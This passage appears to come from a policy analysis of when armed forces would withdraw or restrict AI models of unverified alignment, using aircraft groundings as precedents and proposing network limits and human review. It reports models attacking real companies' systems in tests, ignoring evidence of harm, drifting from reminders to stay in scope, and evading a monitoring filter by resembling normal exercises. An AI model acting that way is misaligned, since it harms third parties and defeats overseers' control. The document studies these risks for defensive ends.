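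The military's growing use of AI is pushing C in both directions. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and the August expansion reached three million workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Having more users makes it harder to give up AI altogether, but having three companies' models on the same platform makes it easier to give up any one of them.

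### Could doubt alone be enough?

The F-22 grounding is the best precedent for withdrawing a model because its alignment is unverified. General Fraser stopped the fleet on doubt alone. An official who wanted to stop Mythos 5 in September 2026 would have had a stronger case, with complete records of harmful acts, experiments showing that better evidence didn't change the model's behaviour, and the developer's own conclusion that the model was misaligned. If uncertainty about a few pilots' dizziness was enough to ground the F-22, this evidence should arguably be enough to withdraw the model.

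One objection to the F-22 comparison is that the pilots fell ill while doing their normal jobs, whereas Claude attacked real companies after testers had removed its filters and told it to hack something. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. That is reassuring if the model is an office assistant, but much less so for armed forces, which may want a model specifically for offensive hacking, where a long task with weak filters and unclear limits would be ordinary use.

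A better reply is that the Air Force could spare the F-22. Its grounding therefore supports withdrawing one suspect model when there are others to use, but not withdrawing every model over a doubt that applies to all of them.

The Chinook HC.2 suggests that unverified alignment would not meet the threshold. The RAF kept flying it with unverified engine software even after the test pilots stopped. A frontier model is even harder to read than that software, and no readable alternative exists. On this view, armed forces have already shown that they will use unverified software if they need it, and the Pentagon's expansion of GenAI.mil after the break-ins is another example.

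But the ministry did keep out of service the HC.3, which no unit had come to rely on. The comparable moment for AI is before a model takes on a new job, such as launching drones without review, when refusing permission would not take away anything the force already has. The Pentagon's inaction in 2026 is also weak evidence of what it would do in a more serious case, since the known break-ins happened outside military operations and the Pentagon was already getting rid of the model with the best-documented problem.

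A general lack of proof that AI is aligned would probably not stop a force from using models it relies on. But a force could plausibly withdraw a model that repeatedly behaved strangely in service, if another model were ready to take over. The main uncertainty is whether anyone would notice the pattern and report it to a commander.

### A restriction short of a halt

In the worked example, suppose a restriction requires a second analyst to check every target against separate intelligence. The check catches nine out of ten errors that would otherwise be missed, and the delay does as much harm as 0.1 wrongful strikes. With a 10 per cent chance of misalignment, the total harm is equivalent to about 0.16 wrongful strikes, compared with 0.63 if the system continues unrestricted and 0.5 if it is stopped and analysts have to work by hand. The restriction is therefore the least harmful option unless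 a trustworthy second model is ready.

A good restriction depends on knowing when the danger arises, and engineers know more about this for the 2026 break-ins than they did for the F-22. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, none of the prompts said which systems were off limits, and at least one task had become impossible. A restriction notice in NAVAIR's style might therefore read as follows:

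- Limit: the model may read and summarise intelligence but may not send commands or connect to outside networks. A person must review any task after an hour. A second analyst must check each target against sources that the model did not summarise.
- Reason: in tests, this model ignored evidence that its actions were harming real systems.
- Lifting: independent testers repeat the exercises, including impossible tasks, and the rate of harmful acts stays below a stated figure.

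The technical limits should work without the model's co-operation. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to stay within its task, it stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays. Three turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40 per cent. A rule in the opening instructions of a ten-hour task is therefore a weak safeguard, while a blocked network connection stays effective throughout.

How much automatic blocking helps depends on the case. One of Anthropic's existing filters would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. The filter had instructions to allow normal hacking exercises, and the research model's attack looked like one. A force that installed such a filter would have to test it on its own tasks.

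How useful a model remains under these limits depends on its job. A model that summarises reports can do nearly all its work, but one meant to attack enemy networks can do almost none without a connection.

Even for summaries, the second analyst is only a partial safeguard. The analyst can catch a false target on the model's list but not a real one the model left off, because there would be no recommendation to check.
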